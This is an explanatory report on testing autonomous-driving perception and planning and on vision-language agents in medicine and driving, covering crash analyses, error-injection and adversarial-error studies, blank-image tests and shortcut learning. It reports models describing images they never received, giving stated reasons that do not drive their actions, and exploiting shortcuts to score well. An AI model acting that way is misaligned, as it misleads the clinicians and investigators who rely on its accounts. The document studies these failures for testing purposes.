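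### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

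The most serious perception error came after the taxi hit her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was then outside the lidar detector's view, and that the taxi's left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over instead of staying put. The taxi moved forward about 20 feet (six metres) at 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath.

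Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further errors. The taxi had little reason to move because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it failed to recognise its position. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her.

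Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, so the planner's choice was consistent with the perception system's output. But the car had tracked a pedestrian just ahead moments earlier and lost sight of her at the moment of impact. A rule against moving until the car had accounted for her might have kept it still, even though it had misclassified the collision.

Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the collision. That conclusion favours Cruise, which paid for the investigation, and it leaves open whether a careful driver would have slowed earlier after seeing a car heading towards a pedestrian in the next lane. The account of what happened after the impact is more credible because it is unfavourable to Cruise and matches the defect described in the company's recall.

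The recall covered 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, Cruise told the regulator that its updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. The document reports no test of the update by the regulator, and Cruise had ceased operations by then. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communications Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, so an assessor relying on that description would have missed the most important error.

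### Planning-critical error

An error is planning-critical if it changes which action the planner chooses. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, proposed a way to measure this. They use the term slightly more broadly, for the part of an error that shifts the planner's preference between two actions, even if the choice stays the same. They call the rest of the error planning-invariant.

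In their example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a road six metres wide, with a traffic cone ahead. Positions across the road run from −3 to 3, and the car will pass over everything between −1 and 1. The cone is actually between −3 and −2, near the left edge, but perception puts it between −1 and 0. The car can drive on, which scores −10 if it hits the cone and 0 otherwise, or brake hard, which always scores −5.

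| | Drive on | Brake hard | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone where it really is | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| Cone where perception puts it | −10 | −5 | Brake hard |

The preference for driving on falls from +5 to −5, a change of −10, so the car brakes for nothing.

Li and Yang split the error by treating it as a vector. The error adds probability between −1 and 0 and removes it between −3 and −2. The difference in score between the two actions is also a vector, with the value −5 in the car's path and +5 elsewhere. The planning-critical part is the component of the error along the score difference. Its squared length is the change in preference squared, divided by the squared length of the score difference: 10² / (6 × 5²), or 2/3. The squared length of the whole error is 2, so one third of the error is planning-critical. The other two thirds are at right angles to the score difference and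 leave the preference unchanged.

The size of an error in metres can therefore be misleading about whether the car will act wrongly. If perception had put the same cone between 2 and 3, it would have been wrong by five metres, but the car would still have driven on correctly. If the cone had really been between −2 and −1, an error of one metre would have been enough to make the car brake.

The idea also fits breast screening. With the earlier Transpara cut-off of 60, a rise from 58 to 61 in a woman's highest region score would have produced the top exam score, but a larger rise from 33 to 56 would not have.

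Li and Yang tested their measure with the planner of QCraft, the driving company where they worked. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second failed to detect a stationary vehicle ahead. Two established measures rated the missed detection as worse the closer the vehicle was. For a car that brakes gently, Li and Yang's measure gave the worst rating at 30 metres, where the car could only just have avoided the collision. At 20 or 25 metres, it would have hit the vehicle even if it had detected it. That ranking makes sense for avoiding collisions, but a late detection can still reduce the speed of impact. Unless the planner's scores include that benefit, the measure will repeat the omission in Uber's emergency rule.

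They also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which their measure disagreed with one of three others. The drivers agreed with their measure in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on which other measure it was compared with. The result supports the ranking, although it reflects drivers' opinions, not crashes. The measure also depends on the planner, so a perception system that passes with one planner needs to be reassessed with another.

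### High scores and bad driving

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used a driving simulator to search for perception errors that cause a crash but are too small for ordinary perception scores to catch. They started with perfect perception and found which vehicle caused a collision when they hid it from the planner. They then shortened the time it was hidden as far as they could while still causing the crash. Finally, a random search restored more detections and added small errors of position and direction, keeping a change only if the perception score rose and the car still crashed.

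In a left turn across traffic, the search found a crash with only one missed detection, 389 correct ones, and an average position error of six centimetres. The perception score was 0.98 out of 1. Across two planners and five scenarios, most of the crash-causing outputs scored above the 99th percentile of a real detector's scores on recorded driving. Crashes were harder to cause in simple lane-following, where the best-scoring one the search found needed 148 missed detections and scored 0.81.

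Small random changes to these sequences usually removed the crash while the perception score stayed high. This suggests that each sequence is rare, but their number is unknown, so their combined probability is too. The team had already tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario, without exposing the problem. A high perception score therefore can't replace a test of the whole car.

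### Perception error models

Testing the whole car in simulation usually requires artificial camera and lidar data, which take a lot of computing power and may not look real to the detector. A perception error model skips that step. It takes the true list of objects in the simulator, adds errors like those of a real perception system, and passes the result to the planner:

action = planner(true world + error)

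Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote such models by hand for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When the car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75% didn't help further. Long gaps in detection caused many more collisions, while frequent short gaps did little harm. When a pedestrian was crossing the road and the chance of losing the track approached one half, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake, much as in Tempe. The planner needs that speed to predict that the pedestrian will enter the car's path, whereas a vehicle straight ahead is already in it.

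The later model learned its errors from data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore and compared its output with human labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones by distance and direction, with four levels of visibility in each. For each combination of zone and visibility level, the model learned how likely an object was to appear or disappear between frames and how far off its detected position was.

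They then ran three sensor set-ups through three scenarios, 500 times each. With a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only car came within one metre of the person in 99.2% of runs. The cars with only lidar, or with camera, lidar and radar, never came that close. The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision.

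In the 2020 study, position errors made little difference, but those were small random errors that tend to average out. The learned model could also include a constant offset, which does not average out. Adding a slow vehicle ahead of the camera-only car made it drive more slowly, which reduced the share of close approaches to 59%.

The comparison applies to one front camera and an old version of Apollo, so it doesn't show whether a modern camera-only car can be safe. The model also generated no false objects, and the team did not check its behaviour against a physical car.

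### Injecting false perceptions

Engineers have long tested computers by deliberately introducing faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, to see what happens. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) introduced faults into the output of perception, so testers need not know which component failed. They use "hallucination" for any false output, including a missed vehicle.

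The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had right of way. The team analysed 18,356 runs, 9,661 of them with injected errors. The odds of a collision here are the chance of a collision divided by the chance of no collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to runs without errors |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
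| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Positions shifted in a line | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

A delay of 20 simulation cycles made no statistically clear difference to the odds of a collision, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled them. This is probably because a gap in traffic leaves some spare time, and a delay becomes dangerous once it has used up that time. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86, and intermittent errors by 2.34.

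The ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere. Rotating the positions to the right was dangerous, but rotating them to the left made little difference. Errors about the third vehicle in line reduced the odds of a collision to about a quarter of normal. These differences probably come from the junction's layout.

One result also suggests a problem with the experiment. With a 1% chance of an error, the average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 1.62 metres, almost as much as with a 50% chance (1.77 metres). The researchers attribute this to the details of the scenario, but switching on the injection software may have changed how the car drove. The collision results are easier to believe, because the odds of a collision rose steeply as errors became more likely.

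### Passing on uncertainty about class

Perception systems could pass class probabilities to the planner, such as 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian, but many pass on only the more likely class. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two prediction programs of nearly identical design, HAICU and Trajectron++, of which only HAICU accepts class probabilities. Both fed the same planner, which avoided the region where another vehicle would be with a chosen probability.

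The test was closed-loop, meaning that the simulated car's actions affected what happened next. Looking eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, on a scale that combines safety, comfort and progress. It did better with HAICU even though HAICU's best guesses of vehicles' future positions were less accurate, with an average error of 12.4 metres against 10.2 for Trajectron++. For a planner that uses the whole range of predicted positions, the shape of that range can matter more than the best guess.

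The result is weaker evidence for passing on class uncertainty than it first appears, because the simulation data contained no class probabilities for HAICU to use in the driving test. A crude program that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction scored 0.72, within the statistical uncertainty of HAICU's result. The researchers also describe HAICU as better calibrated, but a direct measure of calibration was the same for both programs at eight seconds.

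A second experiment tested confidence more directly by shrinking or enlarging the predicted uncertainty before it reached the planner. With HAICU, cutting the variance to a quarter raised progress along the route from 0.60 to 0.70 but left less room for error, reducing the average time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. With Trajectron++, the results showed no clear pattern. Rescaling the confidence of a badly calibrated predictor is therefore not a reliable fix.

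### When errors compound and when feedback corrects them

Many planner tests are open-loop, meaning that after each decision the tester moves the car back to where the human driver actually was. Shah and colleagues point out that this hides how errors build up, because a bad decision never affects what the car observes next.

A simple equation describes the difference:

next offset = a × current offset + new error

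Suppose an error pushes a car two centimetres to the left at every step, with ten steps a second. If nothing corrects it (a = 1), the car is one metre off course after five seconds. If the steering removes a tenth of the offset at each step (a = 0.9), the offset levels off at 20 centimetres. If being off course makes perception or steering worse, so that the offset grows by 5% at each step (a = 1.05), the car is 4.2 metres off after five seconds.

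Feedback corrects only errors the car can observe. If a knock has twisted the camera so that the lane appears 30 centimetres too far left, the steering will bring the car 30 centimetres off centre and hold it there.

The correction also has to come in time. Uber's car kept receiving new data about Herzberg, but its software repeatedly discarded earlier information about her and detected the danger too late for the car to stop. An eagle camera gets a clearer picture as the bird approaches, but the bird may then be too close for the turbine blades to slow in time. A woman wrongly cleared in breast screening may not have another mammogram for two years.

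In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how badly mistakes can compound in systems that learn by copying people. Suppose a driving system has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers within one step, it averages 0.1 mistakes per run. But if its first mistake takes it into situations that no human driver showed it, it may get every later step wrong. A run has about a 10% chance of a first mistake, which leaves 50 steps on average, so the system could average about five bad steps per run. This is a worst case, and training on recoveries from mistakes can lower the figure.

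### Networks trained end to end

Most of these methods need a list of objects in which to find or insert an error, and a pure end-to-end network does not produce one. Sadeghi and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems. Li and Yang applied their measure to a neural planner by using the probability it gave each trajectory in place of a score, but that planner received detected objects as input. None of the experiments described above tested a network that drives directly from camera images.

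Errors still compound in these networks, especially when they learn by imitation. The networks can also learn the wrong cue. Pim de Haan and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a network whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking very well from the light, so it would score well on an open-loop test, but it can then fail to brake for a pedestrian when it drives by itself.

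A tester can still change the input and see whether the action changes. If erasing a pedestrian from the image does not change the braking, the network was not responding to the pedestrian. The tester can also delay the frames or rotate the camera and see whether the car recovers as it keeps driving. These tests can expose dangerous behaviour, and a runtime monitor may catch some of it on the road, but neither identifies the cause.

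Even an end-to-end system that outputs a list of detected objects can identify a pedestrian correctly and still drive as if nobody were there. In Tempe, investigators could trace the crash to a rule that discarded tracks, and Uber could change that rule. With a pure end-to-end network, investigators would have had the sensor recordings and the driving commands, but no record of how the software classified Herzberg or what path it predicted for her.

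## Checking agents built on vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe the scene in words before it chooses an action, which appears to give investigators a record that a pure end-to-end network lacks. But the description may be wrong, and the agent may base later steps on it without checking the image again.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PathVQA, a collection of questions about pathology images. The first of several AI agents chose the correct answer, A, but it described a specimen label as a surgical clamp and mistook the picture for a view of an operation. The other agents built on this description, and they all finally agreed on B, which was wrong.

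A model that receives only a tool's description of a picture can't check it against the picture. Even a model that receives the picture can rely on a false description that it wrote itself, because it generates each new word from the picture, the question and everything it has written so far.

### An audit of medical agent teams

Medical multi-agent systems imitate a hospital case conference. Several copies of a model take roles such as radiologist or surgeon, discuss a case and settle on an answer. Zhu and colleagues tested six of these systems on six sets of medical questions, three of them with images. They ran each system with several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the same model for every agent in a team.

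GPT-5.2 generated candidate failure labels for 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts reduced these to ten categories. Experts who then read another 360 logs found no failure outside the ten. An automated auditor then followed 14,400 cases and recorded failures without interfering.

| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | States a fact or visual finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
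| Reading the case | Answers without using the image or other required input | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Assigns a specialist role that does not fit the question | 22.7% |
| Discussion | Replies without any specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Repeats initial views | 98.4% |
| Discussion | Leaves a conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | Accepts an answer because of the role of the agent that gave it | 28.8% |
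| Decision | Contradicts its own earlier round | 18.5% |
| Decision | Overlooks incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
| Decision | Lets a wrong majority override a correct minority | 5.1% |

Unsupported findings are more worrying than repetition, which had the highest rate but does no harm when the repeated view is correct. They often stayed in the discussion once an agent had introduced them, and they affected 36% of cases on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

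The percentages are approximate. Experts rejected 48 of the 200 auditor alarms they checked, and they found six failures among 200 steps the auditor had cleared. The auditor also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models it was evaluating.

One system assigned agents the roles of radiologist, internist and surgeon to interpret a microscope slide of the cervix, but left out a pathologist, the specialist who normally reads such slides. In another system, two specialist agents repeatedly chose answer A for a pelvic scan, but the agent that wrote the conclusion chose B, following the agent labelled "Radiology". The label carried little information because the same model played every role.

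Deference of this kind appeared in 35% of first-round conclusions and 69% of third-round ones. Part of the rise is probably due to selection, because several of the systems stop once the agents agree, which leaves the harder cases for later rounds. Extra discussion improved accuracy for some combinations of model and question set, but many did worse than a single model that was already strong. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare each stated finding with the original image and to rerun the case with the correction if an early finding is false.

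### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

In *UCAgents*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep agents' attention on the image by restricting their discussion. Two agents first read the image separately. If they agree, a supervisor checks their reasons against the image. If they disagree, or the supervisor disagrees with them, two critics each look for flaws in one answer. A leader then asks each critic one question and decides.

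With GPT-4, now an old model, the system answered 71.3% of PathVQA questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for a single agent. A second look at the image can help. On one chest X-ray, the first two agents reported no mass, but the supervisor noticed a small nodule and the system answered correctly.

It failed on a question about whether a slide showed branching papillae, which are finger-like growths, covered by a particular kind of cell. Both agents described these structures and the supervisor confirmed them, but they weren't there. Feng and colleagues conclude that review can catch faulty logic but not a misperception that every agent shares. When both agents and the supervisor agreed on a PathVQA answer, they were right only 73.5% of the time. Using a different model as supervisor might have helped, although different models can also fail for the same reasons.

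A system that must always choose an answer cannot act on a warning that an image is too poor to assess. For one chest X-ray, a critic agent reported that the image was too poor to assess the lungs, but the leader agent still answered that they were abnormal, and gave as its reason that they appeared normal.

### From perception to decision in driving

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests perception and decision in sequence, so a tester can see where a model starts to go wrong. It contains 6,650 multiple-choice questions about 1,295 front-camera images. Two experienced drivers labelled each question, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives percentage scores for the two commercial models and the best open one.

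| Level | Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Which object matters most to the decision? | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| Object | What state is a given object in? | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 |
| Scene | What are the weather and light like? | 92.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Scene | Are there special circumstances, such as roadworks? | 46.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Decision | What is the best action? | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 |
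| Decision | How risky would a given action be? | 51.9 | 55.1 | 38.2 |
| Average | | 64.8 | 57.4 | 57.3 |

The other open models, from the Gemma, Llama, LLaVA, Phi and Qwen families, averaged between 34% and 56%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The scene questions were also marked more strictly, and a model got no credit if it selected any wrong option.

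GPT-4.1 chose the best action more often in high-risk scenes (71.8%) than overall. That may reflect better judgement of danger, but a model that habitually recommends slowing down would also do well in scenes where slowing down is usually correct.

Good perception did not reliably lead to good decisions. In the two Qwen models that Tang and colleagues examined, correlations between scores on different tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. This is only moderate evidence of a gap between perception and decision-making, because single right-or-wrong answers are noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero.

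Pairs of similar scenes gave clearer evidence. The smaller LLaVA model chose the right action for 45% of individual images but never for both images in a pair. If its successes had been independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. A model would produce this result if it gave the same answer to both images in a pair when the correct answers differed.

The models also had to write out their reasoning, which the team labelled with nine kinds of error:

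- faulty logic
- a missed visual cue, such as a brake light
- an invented object or detail
- too much reliance on either text or image
- a misjudged position or distance
- a conclusion from too little of the scene
- failure in an unusual situation
- an unstable choice between close alternatives
- wrong priorities

The first three were the most common in both Qwen models. A small model trained to label more cases matched the human labels exactly in only 65% of test cases, which is good enough to look for common patterns but not to diagnose a single failure.

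### Taking the image away

A model can score well on questions about an image without using the image. If the answer to most questions about crossings is "slow down", the model can learn to give that answer whenever the word "crossing" appears. The simplest check is to remove, blank or degrade the image and see how much the score falls.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the images were completely black. Another GPT model marked the answers and favoured detailed explanations, which may have rewarded fluent guesses. Some questions also contained clues, such as which camera had recorded an object and where the object appeared in the frame.

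*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) reported the same behaviour in newer tests of six small open models, which often gave confident driving advice about a blank image. The results also show how an overall score can hide a bias. On real images of mixed weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of questions correctly. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM got 86% right when the answer was no and only 44% when it was yes. A bias towards answering no would be dangerous on a question such as whether the driver should slow down.

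They also added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, and the models changed their answers in 13% to 39% of cases. These figures are hard to judge on their own, because fog should change the answer about headlights but not about whether there is a junction.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models decline to answer when they lack evidence. It pairs each question with two sets of images, one with enough evidence to answer and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving. The five open models answered in 30% to 71% of the cases with too little evidence. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had enough evidence, but in only 1% of pairs did it both answer correctly with enough evidence and decline without it.

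Training on such pairs cut unsupported answers to below 2% in the two models that the team retrained. This is encouraging, but the test removed evidence in the same ways as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the models would also decline to answer when something else, such as a dirty lens, hid the evidence.

A model can answer many medical image questions correctly without seeing the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.9% on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.6% on the same questions without the images. Some of this success without images is legitimate, since a patient's history can point to the diagnosis.

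Vision-language models can describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about missing images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With no image attached, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed urgent conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive a false cancer diagnosis.

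Across six standard tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 35 and 20, so the model keeps 57% of its accuracy above chance.

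Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat both the leading image models and radiologists on the held-out questions. Evidently, many of the answers can be inferred from the test's wording and structure. Accuracy fell when the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so testers who tell a model this may underestimate the problem.

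### How newer models perform

On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases, the best model scored 30% in September 2025. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by 20 November, above trainees (45%) but well below qualified radiologists (83%). Scores can therefore go out of date within months. The second version of the exam lets models answer "I don't know", but many still gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

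*ABRA* (May 2026) tests how well radiology agents read images separately from how well they do the rest of the job. The agents had to operate an image viewer and record findings, sometimes with the correct findings supplied and sometimes from the images alone. They could operate the software, but most could hardly locate what they were supposed to mark. When the agents had to find it themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for marking findings fell from 1.00 to 0.02, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.98 to 0.03. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest without help, at 0.25.

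*CaseScope* (November 2026) tested newer models on pathology cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of cases in one collection and 37.8% in another, while GPT-5.6-sol did so in 39.9% and 25.2%. Pathology images differ from X-rays, so these results can't show how much the same models have improved at radiology.

For driving, the November 2026 tests by Gangisetty and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues covered only small open models, so they don't measure what the largest commercial models can do now. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best model, Gemma-4-12B, answered 67.3% of questions correctly when it had enough evidence.

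### Rare scenes and instructions

The main argument for vision-language models is that they may cope with scenes nobody planned for. A conventional detector usually recognises a fixed list of classes. A model trained on a vast range of pictures and text may also recognise an overturned horse trailer or understand a handwritten "road closed" sign. It can follow a passenger's request to stop after the next junction, and it can explain its choices in ordinary language.

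The evidence on unusual scenes is mixed so far. In Drive-P2D, special circumstances such as roadworks and accidents were the weakest area for both commercial models, although newer ones may do better. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, found that generating language affected performance on only a small fraction of simulated routes, where it could help or hurt a great deal. They added a small program that decides, frame by frame, whether the model should generate language or choose an action directly. This raised the success rate by 8.9% over the original model and made the system 2.5 times as fast. The system completed 76.2% of runs in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, which is promising for research but far from good enough for a driverless car.

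These results support using language selectively. Using a vision-language model only as an adviser, as Waymo does, also limits the damage from a bad description.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is useful to an investigator only if it reflects what produced the action. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model made its decision. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with better trajectories. Further training improved faithfulness by 4% over one existing method and 18% over another, so the problem can be at least partly reduced.

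*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, points out that some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text. With this design, a model could write "braking for the cyclist" when it was braking for a red light.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes two ways to check a driving model's written reasoning. The tester can edit the reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes. If the text now reads "road clear, continue" and the car still stops for a pedestrian, the text wasn't controlling the braking and is a poor guide to why the car stopped. The tester can also erase the cited object from the image and run the model again. If the object was a pedestrian and the model still mentions one, its explanation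 doesn't depend on the image.

Reading a model's explanations can't replace these tests, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and their descriptions of missing images.

### A test procedure

A tester needs a few hundred labelled cases from the intended operating conditions, with a good mix of actions among the correct answers. Some cases should contain too little evidence, so that the correct action is to decline or trigger a fallback. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) uses the image substitutions in the first two steps, along with others.

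1. Run every case twice with the correct image. The share of answers that change is the noise level for the later comparisons.
2. Replace the image with plain grey, and then with an image from a different case, without telling the agent. Count how often it answers as if nothing were wrong.
3. Compare its scores with a rule that always gives the most common answer. Suppose the agent gets 150 of 200 cases right with the correct images and 130 with the wrong ones, while the rule gets 120. The score of 75% looks respectable, but the correct images added only 20 right answers.
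4. Erase something that should change the action, such as a pedestrian, and then something that should not, such as a distant parked car.
5. Supply the correct findings as text. Errors that disappear came from perception, and those that remain came from the decision.
6. If several agents work together, insert a false finding into the first description. Count how often the others correct it from the image.
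7. Reverse the agent's stated reason before it acts, if the design allows this, and check whether the action changes.

The tester should set the pass marks before seeing any results and repeat the procedure whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

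## Testing before release and counting how much evidence is enough

A few hundred well-chosen cases can reveal that an agent ignores its images, but they can't show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do, or that a cancer program will work at a hospital its developer has never visited. Supporting those claims requires enough test cases from the places where the system will be used.

### Choosing test cases

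Developers often test an image program by setting aside a random fifth of their images before training. The result is good evidence of how the program will perform on new images from the same hospitals, but weak evidence of how it will perform at a hospital with a different X-ray machine and older patients. A stronger test sets aside whole sites, such as every image from one hospital, every drive in one city or every bird at one wind farm. All images of one patient should also go in the same set, either training or test, or the program may score well by recognising the patient.

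A random split can hide errors in the data, as Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*. They tested programs that grade liver scarring on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. Unknown to them, a software error had cropped an empty region instead of the liver in 115 of the examinations. With a random split, which put all three scanners in the training data, one program had an AUC of 0.726 for recognising cirrhosis on one of the scanners. (AUC is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When they left that scanner out of the training data, the AUC fell to 0.171. They looked for the cause of the gap and found the error.

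A held-out site stops being a fair test once the developer uses its results to improve the program. Pritha and colleagues warn that this scanner is the least clean of the three because they had already checked earlier versions on it. A developer who expects to test many times needs another site whose results nobody sees until the end.

Random samples also contain few rare cases. The test set in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) had 21,770 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Only 82 showed a collapsed lung, and four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner. A program that detected all four could still have a true sensitivity of 40% on that make.

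The tester can add diseased patients on purpose, which gives better estimates of sensitivity but inflates the positive predictive value. If half the patients in the test have cancer, a program with 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, as in the earlier screening example, will be right in 98% of its alarms, compared with 30% in screening. The added cases should be as difficult as those in practice, because textbook tumours are easy to spot.

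For a car, the rare cases to add include children, people in wheelchairs and people lying in the road. The tester should report results separately for each of these groups, and for night and rain, because good results in daylight can outweigh bad ones in the dark in the average. Someone also has to check the labels. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five X-rays themselves and found that three showed chest drains the automatic labels had missed.

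### Shortcut learning

A program can score well by learning something that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and chest X-rays provide some of the clearest examples.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The network could have used such a rule, because a similar network could identify the hospital system in more than 99.9% of images.

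The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both systems together and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there. But the AUC was also lower within each original system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for the NIH alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from telling the two systems apart.

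Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, create a more dangerous shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues cite a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which an earlier network recognised collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. Patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

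Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built COVID-19 detectors the way several published ones were built, taking positive and negative images from different sources. The detectors lost half their performance on outside data. The researchers then took the small letters that mark left or right on an X-ray and swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches did, so the detectors were relying partly on the letters.

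The letters differed between sources, but other shortcuts can work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of images. If COVID-19 was more common among men at both places, a detector could improve its score on the outside test by recognising men. Testers therefore need to alter suspected shortcuts directly as well as test at new sites.

### Whether newer programs do better

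Later work has only partly reduced the problem. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings labelled in both the NIH data and the test site's data, one network's AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is probably due to more accurate labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on each one.

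The threshold for raising an alarm transferred much worse. At the NIH, the same network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected 0.8%, or one image out of 121. It still ranked the Stanford images fairly well, but hardly any scores reached the NIH threshold. A hospital can correct this by choosing a new threshold from its own labelled cases, but only if someone tests the program there before anyone relies on it.

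It is hard to predict whether a program will mainly raise more false alarms or miss more cases on outside data. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six programs, all of which did somewhat worse on such data. The largest drops were often in specificity, which means more false alarms, but the main problem with lung fluid at Stanford was missed cases.

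Newer medical models still carry information about where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner from the models' internal representations of X-rays, with 85.7% accuracy. A model can carry this information without using it for the diagnosis, so the result shows only that a shortcut is available. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a vision-language model, recognised collapsed lungs almost as well without drains (0.812) as with them (0.840). That is encouraging, but they still found signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence developed, and the drain labels were unreliable.

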